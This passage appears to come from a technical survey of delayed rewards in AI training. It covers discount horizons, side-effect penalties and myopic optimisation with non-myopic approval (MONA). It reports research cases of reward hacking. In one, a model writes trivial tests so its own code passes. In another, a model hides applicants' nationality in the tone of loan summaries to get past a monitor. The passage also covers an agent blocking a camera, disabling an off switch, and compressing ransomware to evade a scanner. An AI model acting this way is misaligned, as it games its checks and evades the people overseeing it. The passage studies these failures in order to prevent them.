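These numbers include only people whose late outcome the developer learns. If only 70 per cent answer the final survey, each group has to start with about 56,000 people to keep 40,000, and the result may be biased if different kinds of people answer in the two groups. Testing ten late variables requires a stricter threshold for each, which raises the 40,000 to about 67,000. If facts known beforehand explain half of the variation in the outcome, adjusting for them halves the number needed. A large chatbot provider could easily find this many users, but the study of 200 shoppers described earlier was far too small to detect effects of this size.

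Finally, the developer tests whether the early scores carry the whole effect. The regression of Y on S and A isn't reliable, as the streaming example showed, but random assignment allows a simpler comparison. The developer fits the index μ to earlier data and subtracts the predicted effect from the measured one:

$$\hat\Delta=(\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0)-(\bar\mu_1-\bar\mu_0)$$

The bars are averages over the users of each model. For the reassuring chatbot, the measured effect is −0.3 and the predicted effect is +0.5, so the gap is −0.8. With 40,000 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is about ±0.014 standard deviations, so a gap close to zero means that any error in the index is very small for this comparison. A large gap means that the index failed, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a direct effect, a hidden common factor or a changed relation between early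 and late outcomes.

A small gap shows that the index worked for these two models. A model trained harder on the same reward may learn to give replies that neither of them gave, so the developer has to repeat the test after substantial further training. Sigerson and colleagues likewise advise against applying an index from one class of experiment to another. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for checking an index, and that even a few such experiments are worth running.

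This procedure misses effects on people who don't use the system. Recruiters, for example, receive applications from users of both models, so assigning individual job seekers to models at random can't show how the recruiters' work changes. A developer could assign whole towns instead, but then each town counts as one observation. With 100 towns per group, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect is about 0.4 times the standard deviation across towns.

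## Longer horizons and side-effect penalties

A developer who knows that a reward leaves out something important can lengthen the horizon so that the later outcome enters the reward, or subtract a penalty whenever the system causes lasting changes to its surroundings. A longer horizon makes learning slower and noisier, while a penalty can discourage changes that people want.

### How far ahead a discounted reward looks

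Lengthening the horizon usually takes both longer episodes and a higher discount factor γ. A reward that arrives k steps after an action has a weight of γ^k. At γ = 0.99, an effect 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and an effect 500 steps away counts 0.7 per cent as much. The weights of all future steps add to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon | Delay that halves the weight | Weight after 500 steps |
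|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 steps | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 61% |

How quickly a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later effects depends on the length of a step. At γ = 0.99, an effect loses half its weight after about 69 steps, which is just over an hour if a thermostat acts every minute and about ten weeks if a wholesaler's buyer acts once a day.

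A small change in γ can have a large effect on behaviour. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent designed to value information with one that planned for reward alone. A diagnosis task and a choice among options with unknown rewards both required several observations before the information became useful. At γ = 0.9 the two agents behaved identically. At γ = 0.99 the agent designed to value information had a higher success rate than the other agent, by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 in the choice task.

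A longer horizon can also make an agent's choice worse before making it better. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the best branch is the same for very small and very large γ, but different in between. Suppose a careful repair to a program earns a coding agent 1 point immediately and 10 more points 20 steps later for preventing failures, while a new feature earns 3 points after three steps. The repair has the higher discounted value when γ is below about 0.7 or above about 0.9. Raising γ from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore makes the agent switch from the repair to the feature, even though the feature earns less in total.

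### Why delayed rewards make learning noisy

Policy-gradient training credits an action with the rewards that follow it, and a longer horizon includes more rewards that have nothing to do with the action. If each step adds independent random variation with variance σ², the variance of the discounted sum is

$$\sigma^2\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{2k}=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9, 50σ² at γ = 0.99 and 500σ² at γ = 0.999. The number of episodes needed to detect a difference of a given size grows in proportion.

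If the effect of an action arrives k steps later, discounting also shrinks it by γ^k, so the number of episodes needed is proportional to 1/(γ^{2k}(1 − γ²)). For an effect ten steps away, that number is lowest at γ ≈ 0.95. At γ = 0.999, training takes about 18 times as many episodes, because a horizon much longer than the delay adds noise and hardly any signal.

### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

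Even if distant rewards matter, an agent with little data may do better by ignoring some of them. In 2015 Jiang and colleagues proved a result of this kind for agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. They judged the plans with the developer's own discount factor, γ_eval, but let the agent plan with a smaller one, γ. *POMRL* (2022) explains that their bound on the resulting loss balances two terms. If rewards are never negative and never exceed R_max, looking less far ahead costs at most

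$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term comes from errors in the learned model. It increases with γ and vanishes with unlimited data.

Suppose a delivery robot has driven each street in a town only five times, so its estimates of driving time are rough. A plan that looks two streets ahead relies on only two of these estimates. If the robot compares every route across town, the route that looks fastest will often be the one whose driving time it underestimates most. With a longer horizon, more policies can look optimal under some version of the learned model, so it is easier to fit the noise.

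*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates this in randomly generated environments, with 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, ranging from 5 to 50 ten-step runs. Intermediate discount factors worked best, and the best discount factor rose with the number of runs the agent learned from. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a similar argument about systems that learn the reward from a few expert demonstrations.

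These environments are tiny, and developers don't usually train language models by planning with a learned model. But the trade-off between looking further ahead and fitting noise applies more generally. A developer with only a few hundred outcomes measured after a year may get a better policy from a reward that covers only the first month.

### Credit assignment for language-model agents

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. It is difficult when a language-model agent makes many decisions and gets one score at the end. If 50 independent decisions contribute equally to the score, each explains only 2 per cent of the score's variance, but simple training methods give all 50 the same credit.

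One way to reduce the noise is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict the rewards still to come. Training can then use the next reward plus the critic's prediction, instead of waiting for the whole sum. This removes much of the random variation, but any mistakes in the critic's predictions affect what the policy learns.

*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) describes a two-part recommender. A language model chooses categories of content, and a smaller network, trained with PPO and a critic, chooses items within them. After each session, the language model writes a short reflection on what worked. It later receives a sample of these reflections, weighted toward those from high-scoring sessions.

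Xia and colleagues report that their system produced higher long-term satisfaction than earlier reinforcement learning methods. But they tested it on simulated users, measured satisfaction by signals such as clicks and ratings, and counted a single session as "long-term." The language model learned only through the reflections in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how well training the model itself can assign credit for delayed results. Bansal and colleagues did train a language model on delayed results in their simulated wholesale business, but found no clear gain in profit.

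### Updating a forecast while the reward arrives

Many delayed rewards become easier to predict as time passes, so a developer doesn't have to choose between a crude early measure and a long wait. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a podcast recommender that uses these improving predictions. Several of the researchers worked at Spotify, which now uses the method. The reward is the number of days a user listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A show released last week has no complete counts yet, but its first week of listening data already helps predict them.

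The system represents each show by 60 unknown numbers, its average listening on each of the 60 days. It uses data from earlier shows to make a starting estimate of these numbers and to estimate how they vary together. With each new day of data, it updates its estimates for all 60 days, including those still to come.

Suppose earlier shows averaged 10 listening days, with a standard deviation of 4 between shows, and first-week listening had a correlation of 0.8 with the full count of listening days. If a new show's first week is one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 days. With enough listeners to average out individual differences, the forecast's standard deviation falls from 4 to 4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.4, and some uncertainty remains until the real counts replace the forecast. Unlike a surrogate index, the method doesn't assume that the early data capture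 the whole effect.

To choose a recommendation, the system draws a plausible value for each show from its forecast and picks the highest, which gives uncertain shows a chance. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on its regret, the average reward lost by not always recommending the best show. Apart from a small rounding error, regret on day t is at most

$$e^{-I_t}\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2K\log K}{\sigma^2/v+n_t}}$$

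K is the number of shows, and n_t is the number of past recommendations with complete 60-day counts. σ² is the variance in reward between listeners to the same show, and v is the variance between the shows' average rewards. I_t measures how much information the incomplete counts provide about a show's average reward. Before any count is complete, n_t = 0, so extra listeners can lower the bound only by increasing I_t. In the example above, e^{−I_t} is 0.6, so the first week of data lowers the bound by 40 per cent.

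Zhang and colleagues used real listening data to simulate choosing among 200 shows. A system that waited for complete counts made no progress for 60 days, and one that used only whether listeners returned on the second day never learned to choose well. The forecasting system did almost as well as a hypothetical system with immediate access to all 60 days of data. But it did no better than the system that waited when the researchers replaced the starting estimate from earlier shows with an uninformative one.

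Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users. The tested version ranked shows by their forecasts without deliberately trying uncertain ones. It produced 7 per cent more listening days per displayed recommendation than a system that waited for complete counts, and over 50 per cent more for recent releases. Users discovered slightly fewer shows overall, so the old system would have scored better on discoveries alone.

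### Penalising lasting change

Longer horizons and updated forecasts both require someone to measure the later outcome and decide what it is worth. A side-effect penalty instead discourages unnecessary changes in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

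Here d measures how far the new situation deviates from a baseline situation s′, and β sets how strong the penalty is. A robot would then lose more by breaking a vase than it gained from a shorter route across the room. But it could still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette would outweigh the penalty.

Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other situations:

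$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max\{0,\;R(s';x)-R(s;x)\}$$

The present situation is s, the baseline is s′, and the sum runs over all n possible situations x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is in situation x and 0 if it can't get there from s. Otherwise, it decreases with the number of steps needed to reach x, unless the designer chooses not to discount.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it aside and leaves it movable. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either route, so a simple penalty for irreversibility treats them the same. The agent trained with that penalty pushed the box into the corner, while the agent trained with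 relative reachability took the longer route. For example, if pushing the box into the corner put 60 of 100 situations out of reach and pushing it aside put 20 out of reach, the undiscounted relative reachability penalties would be 0.6 and 0.2.

### The choice of baseline

A penalty also depends on the baseline, which is the situation the designer compares the present one with. The 2018 paper examines three baselines, and each can create a bad incentive.

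| Baseline | Comparison | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that others cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent ignores harm that has become the default |

In a gridworld with a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt on its way to the goal, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. With the inaction baseline and discounted reachability, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have without the rescue.

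Agents with no penalty mostly behaved well in these two worlds. On a scale where 0 is the bad behaviour and 1 is the best possible, they scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. The penalties with the wrong baseline lowered both scores to 0.

The stepwise baseline avoided both failures by penalising each change only once, when the agent makes it. But it compares the agent's action with doing nothing, which isn't always sensible. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent would face no penalty for spilling it.

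### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in the agent's ability to earn other rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and let Q_i(s, a) be the highest discounted total of auxiliary reward i that it could earn after taking action a. Its training reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

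The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step, so the baseline is stepwise. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not the optimisation pressure of earlier sections. The auxiliary rewards can be random. In the gridworld with the box, five random rewards were enough to keep the agent from jamming the box, because a jammed box interferes with many different goals.

Turner and colleagues compared several penalties in five gridworlds, and only the full version of AUP succeeded in all five. In one, a switch turns the agent off after two steps unless the agent disables it. A penalty that counts only lost abilities doesn't discourage disabling the switch, because an agent that stays on can do more. AUP therefore penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

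This also makes AUP penalise useful changes. If a stop-smoking chatbot had an auxiliary reward that depended on its users' health, the penalty would treat a lasting improvement the same as a decline. In the gridworlds, a strong penalty could stop the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty was λ. When λ was above 1, the penalty exceeded the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the agent never reached it.

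AUP also has trouble with delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is one point per step for staying on. The basic formula compares disabling the off switch now with waiting one step. Because the agent could still disable the switch after waiting, the penalty is only 1 before scaling. A comparison with being switched off would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments. A version that used the one-step comparison disabled the switch. The full version avoids this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice, but that requires an accurate model of the environment.

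### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done later in the same place. The agent gets an extra reward for leaving possible future tasks achievable:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T)=\beta\,D(s_T)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s_T)}\big]$$

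F(i) is the probability of future task i, and N_i(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from situation s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. This version has no baseline, and it made the agent interfere with events, such as a person eating food, that would rule out future tasks.

The improved version adds a hypothetical second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. It replaces N_i(s) with the larger of N_i(s) and N_i(s′), where s′ is the second agent's situation. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, N_i(s′) is infinite for any task that needs the sushi, so that task adds nothing to the reward, whatever the first agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this change removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where actions have fixed results. In their gridworlds,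 the improved agent avoided both interference and side effects.

They explain the choice of baseline with the example of an agent that has to leave a house to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. It would have an incentive to close the door if the baseline were a world where it had stayed at home.

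However, the same comparison made the earlier agent put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. According to the 2020 paper, the future-task reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability in deterministic environments, so it probably shares this weakness. Closing the door and returning the vase both bring the world closer to what would have happened without the agent. The formula can't distinguish between them because it contains no information about which outcome people want.

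### Applying the penalties to language models

All three penalties were developed in gridworlds, and they are hard to compute elsewhere. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of situations. Ten objects with ten possible positions each give ten billion situations and about 10²⁰ pairs. AUP needs only a set of auxiliary value functions, so it should scale better, but someone still has to choose the auxiliary rewards and train a value function for each.

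The baseline is also less clear for a language model. If a user asks whether chest pain is serious, saying nothing isn't a neutral choice. If a coding agent leaves a repository untouched, the company may lose customers because of a bug it asked the agent to fix.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied a penalty based on AUP to a language-model agent's choices in text adventure games. The penalty reduced ethical violations while largely preserving the game reward, but the method needs a safe default action and isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. Because the method filters the actions of an already trained model, the result isn't evidence that a side-effect penalty would work as a training reward.

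### Choosing between a longer horizon and a penalty

Suppose a coding agent finds a table of old customer records that nothing seems to use. Deleting the table might break next month's accounts, or it might remove data that the company should no longer hold. A side-effect penalty would discourage the deletion immediately, without anyone having to measure either outcome or put a value on it, but the penalty would be the same in both cases.

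A reward based on results from the following month could distinguish the two cases, but only if someone recorded both the accounting failures and the privacy problems and decided how much each mattered. Training would also need enough examples to separate the effect of one deletion from everything else that happened that month. The longer horizon would reinforce any sequence of actions that improved the recorded results, including ones the developer would not have approved.

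## Using an overseer's forecast instead of the outcome

A developer can ask an overseer, either a person or another model, to estimate how useful each action will be instead of waiting to see its later effects. The estimate becomes the reward, and what happens afterwards doesn't change it. This gives up the information that later effects would provide, but an agent rewarded for those effects may learn plans that its overseer doesn't understand.

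### The case against rewarding distant results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with AlphaGo, the program that played Go against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in their second game looked like a blunder, and experts saw only later that it was brilliant. AlphaGo could safely learn such moves because the rules of Go define winning exactly. If a reward is flawed, a plan that the overseer doesn't understand may score highly because it is good or because it exploits the flaw, and the overseer may have no way to tell which.

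Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on multi-step reward hacking, which they define as a policy getting a high return from an unwanted strategy that requires at least two steps, neither of which is enough alone. For example, an agent trained to make money online might discover that it can email ransomware. A basic scanner would catch the malicious code, but an agent trained against the scanner may learn to compress the code first so that the scanner misses it. Compressing a file earns nothing by itself, so the agent learns to do it only because training credits that step with the ransom that arrives later.

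The usual remedy for bad behaviour is to correct the reward, but this requires someone to notice the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues therefore try to remove the incentive to learn plans that lead to it.

### How MONA assigns credit

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose the action a that maximises these two quantities:

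$$\begin{aligned}\text{Ordinary training:}\quad & r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\\ \text{MONA:}\quad & r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\end{aligned}$$

The immediate reward r^I can equal r. The approval r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. It replaces the sum of later rewards, and the overseer must give it without observing the action's consequences.

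A developer training this way collects episodes as usual, splits them into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to, so a step might be one message or one web request. RLHF on single replies already works like this, so MONA changes training only for agents that act over many steps.

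In the ransomware example, MONA would reward the compression step based only on what the overseer thinks of compressing an outgoing file. Compressing the file doesn't look more useful than sending it as it is, so training wouldn't favor it, even if the overseer suspects nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a diagram of which quantities influence which others. Under MONA, an agent has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the overseer's approval, but not later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. The theorem covers only incentives from training, so a network could still acquire long-term aims in other ways.

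MONA can also train an agent to outperform its overseer. Suppose a chess coach can accurately judge her own chances of winning from any position, but often overlooks good moves. An agent that considers every legal move and picks the one leading to the position she rates highest will play at least as well as she does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent will do at least as well as any expert whose expected later return is used as the approval. If the approval is instead the expected return under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy.

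### A model that writes its own tests

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a separate copy of the model scored for validity and correctness. It then wrote the code, and its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the code passed. Nobody scored how thoroughly the tests covered the problem. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

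The test score had a tenth of the code score's weight. The table applies these weights to invented results to show how each method credits the first step.

| Tests written | Weighted test score | Share passed later | Ordinary credit | MONA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| One trivial test, repeated ten times | 0.09 | 1.0 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training and MONA received the same scores in the experiment, but only ordinary training passed the code score back to the test-writing step. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically repeated a single trivial test. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The code reward also deducted 0.002 per character, so leaving out the sorting function raised the reward by 0.016.

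Across ten runs of each method, models given ordinary training earned more of the measured reward than models trained with MONA, but their code did much worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both sets of models tried out the trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. Farquhar and colleagues present these results as curves and don't give final scores in the text.

### Hidden information in loan summaries

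A second experiment also had two steps. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

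The ordinarily trained model exceeded this limit, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income just above her expenses had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped nationalities in the applications, the model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed close to 0.4.

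The monitor contributed little to this result. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the outcome was about the same. They suspect the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

Another version of the experiment shows why the overseer shouldn't use outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the decision's score as the approval. Although they still optimised one step at a time, the agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, this time to the frozen model. They cite this as a danger of simulated hindsight, which Liang and colleagues used to improve shopping advice. Simulated hindsight and MONA address different problems, and MONA does nothing to prevent flattery because flattery needs only one reply.

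Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but returned to ordinary bidding, as they did under MONA. So a longer horizon can give an agent an incentive to follow a multi-step plan that it doesn't reliably learn.

### Blocking the camera in a gridworld

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, involves longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four board is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. Since an episode lasts at most 50 steps, the step penalties total at most 0.5, so the second box adds more reward than the extra steps subtract.

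For the approval, the researchers calculated how well a policy that pushes in only one box would do from each situation. An agent optimised one step at a time with this approval learned the intended behaviour, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports final rates from data that the original team released for training with PPO:

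| Training | Blocks the camera to score twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the policy learned to stop when trained with MONA. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the trick.

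Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable. A longer horizon restored good performance, and even with large errors, the agent did the task without blocking the camera at some horizon. But the researchers could find that horizon because they could recognise blocking the camera as a trick. A developer who doesn't know what to look for would have to guess how long a horizon is safe.

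The approval in this environment came from an exact calculation, which real tasks rarely allow. Heath replaced it with two simple learned classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for camera blocking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. His best version never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. An agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained this version for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the cheating back.

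### Choosing an overseer and accepting the cost

How much safety MONA provides depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent learns only steps the overseer could build on |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge it |
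| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | It may foresee a high score without revealing the trick behind it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task for real | This is ordinary training |

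They expect the second method to be right in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have devised or carried out.

The main drawback of MONA is that it can't teach an agent a good strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they would try better monitoring first. They make an exception when a safety property is so important that the developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures.

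Developers must also choose the size of a step. If a coding agent writes and installs a whole program in one step, MONA does not protect against a trick inside that program. In the test-writing experiment, a model could still cheat in a single step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Steps should be small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but smaller steps require more judgements.

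### Does myopic training remove the incentive or move it?

Critics of myopic training point out that perfect approval would bring back the incentives it is supposed to remove. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected total reward after taking action a in situation s. An agent trained one step at a time on Q* learns the same best actions as one trained on the reward r over the whole horizon. If r is flawed and blocking the camera raises the total, training on a perfect forecast of that total will also reward blocking the camera.

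The equivalence also works in the other direction. For any approval function M, one can define a reward

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next situation. Rearranging this gives M(s, a) = R + γ max M(s′, a′), the equation that defines the best achievable long-run return. Ordinary training on R therefore has the same best policies as myopic training on M. The critics conclude that myopia in itself can't be what makes the agent safe.

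Another objection to MONA is that it makes more work for the overseer. Suppose an agent negotiates with a supplier by email. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the supplier's answer before rewarding the agent. Under MONA, the overseer has to judge each email when the agent sends it, which requires understanding negotiation well enough to know which emails will help.

The forecast can also expose the overseer to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a charity's newsletters one at a time, and the later ones will contain misleading claims about the charity's results. To judge the first newsletter accurately, the overseer may have to imagine the later ones in enough detail to be misled by them. A less detailed forecast would avoid this, but might be too vague to train a skilled writer.

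Defenders reply that the equivalence assumes perfect forecasts, and that mistakes have different effects under the two methods. Suppose the reward wrongly gives 10 points for a situation ten steps away. With γ = 0.99, ordinary training adds about 9 points to the value of the first step towards it, so one mistake reinforces the whole route. Under MONA, the overseer would also have to approve of the earlier steps for the route to be reinforced. The equivalent reward R doesn't remove this difference, because calculating R requires the approvals. Converting the approvals into R would only make the agent work out again which actions deserve credit.

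This reply is convincing when the overseer doesn't know what the steps lead to. It is much weaker when the overseer knows the outcome and wrongly thinks it is good, because that mistake would make every step towards it look useful. MONA protects against plans the overseer would not have endorsed, but not against the overseer's own mistakes.

An overseer would have less to forecast if it watched the whole episode before approving each step. But if the agent's early steps make the final result look better than it is, the overseer will approve all of them. The loan experiment with the frozen model showed a similar failure. Defenders of using forecasts prefer to strengthen the overseer, for example by having AI systems debate an action's merits in front of a judge.

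Both sides agree that myopic training can still produce a network that plans far ahead, for example to find chess moves that earn approval. They mainly disagree about whether people can forecast well enough to train capable agents without rewarding harmful plans. The MONA experiments show that rough, incomplete scores can be enough for two-step tasks. They don't show whether the method works when the overseer has to judge an action by its effects over months.

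### When a forecast is treated as a reward

Feedback from people often contains a forecast even when the developer asks only about what has happened. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what can go wrong if training adds up such feedback over a long episode. Its example has a common situation with a reward of 0, a useful intermediate situation with a reward of −1, and a final goal with a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common situation and usually spends a long time there.

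This could describe an AI driving instructor. Each ordinary lesson has a 1 per cent chance of making the learner ready for the driving test. The instructor can then book the test, which the learner passes, or keep giving lessons to a learner who no longer needs them. After a pass, a new learner starts from the beginning. With M = 100, the numbers are:

| Situation | True reward | Long-run value | 95% reward, 5% value |
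|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lessons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ready for the test | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Test passed | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The long-run value of a situation is how much more reward the best policy can expect from there than from starting in ordinary lessons. Being ready for the test has a high long-run value because success is one step away, although readiness itself earns no reward.

An instructor that always books the test earns an average true reward of 0.97 per step. One that keeps the learner waiting forever earns −1, the worst possible result. But with the mixed feedback in the last column, booking the test averages about 1.02 per step and waiting averages 3.9, so an agent trained to maximise the sum of this feedback will never book the test. With these numbers, this happens once value makes up just over 2 per cent of the feedback.

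Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the agent can reach it only rarely. They also show how the mixing can arise from ordinary reward learning. Suppose people compare pairs of very short clips and consider how promising the last situation in each looks. The standard method assumes that they judged only the rewards within each clip. Under the theorem's conditions, the reward it learns is the long-run value, apart from a constant. With longer clips, it learns some mixture of reward and value.

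A similar failure has occurred in practice. Marklund and colleagues describe work by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because the learned reward gave it points for being close to success. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could fail in the same way by repeating an easy exercise that earns good ratings instead of moving on to the harder ones that would cure the patient.

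The general theorem applies only to the three-situation example, and the researchers say that their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real feedback. The failure also requires a long episode in which the agent can collect the same forecast repeatedly. A chatbot trained on one reply at a time can't do this, but the failure becomes a risk when a developer rates every reply in a long conversation and trains the chatbot to maximise the total.

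### Matching the feedback to the horizon

The driving instructor's problem disappears if training scores each action only by the value of the situation it leads to next. When the learner is ready, waiting leads to a situation worth 97.1 and booking the test leads to one worth 99.0, so the instructor books the test. The ratings are the same as before, but the instructor no longer earns 97.1 repeatedly for waiting.

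Feedback and horizon therefore have to match:

| Feedback | One step at a time | Summed over the episode |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened so far | Ignores later effects | Takes later effects into account, but can reinforce plans nobody understands |
| A forecast of later value | Learns what the overseer expects to help | Counts the same expected benefit repeatedly |

Developers who want to optimise over the whole horizon should ask raters to judge only what has already happened. Those who ask for a forecast should optimise one step at a time. Raters may find it hard to separate forecasts from outcomes, so the wording of the question matters. For example, "Is the learner ready?" prompts raters to forecast, whereas "Did the learner pass?" is about an outcome.

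A forecast can be included in a sum of rewards over several steps if it counts only once. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that adds up the actual rewards over a fixed number of steps, then adds a single approval for everything later. Another way is to reward each change in the forecast instead of the forecast itself. A driving instructor that keeps a ready learner waiting would then earn 97.1 − 97.1 = 0 from the forecast. Ng and colleagues proved this cancellation for potentials. But the forecasts have to be consistent, because if the overseer rates the learner slightly higher after every unnecessary lesson, the instructor can still earn reward by waiting.

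### Effects that the overseer doesn't foresee

MONA's reward omits any effect the overseer fails to foresee, just as a hurried rater's would. Suppose a coding agent speeds up a shop's website by storing copies of its pages, and the overseer approves without realising that customers will see outdated prices. Ordinary training could use the customers' complaints if someone recorded them and included them in the reward, but MONA can't, because they arrive after the overseer's approval.

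The covariance condition still applies. If the overseer prefers copies that never expire because they make the site faster, training will increase the number of outdated prices. MONA prevents the agent from learning a multi-step plan that exploits the overseer's mistake, but here a single step is enough to cause outdated prices.

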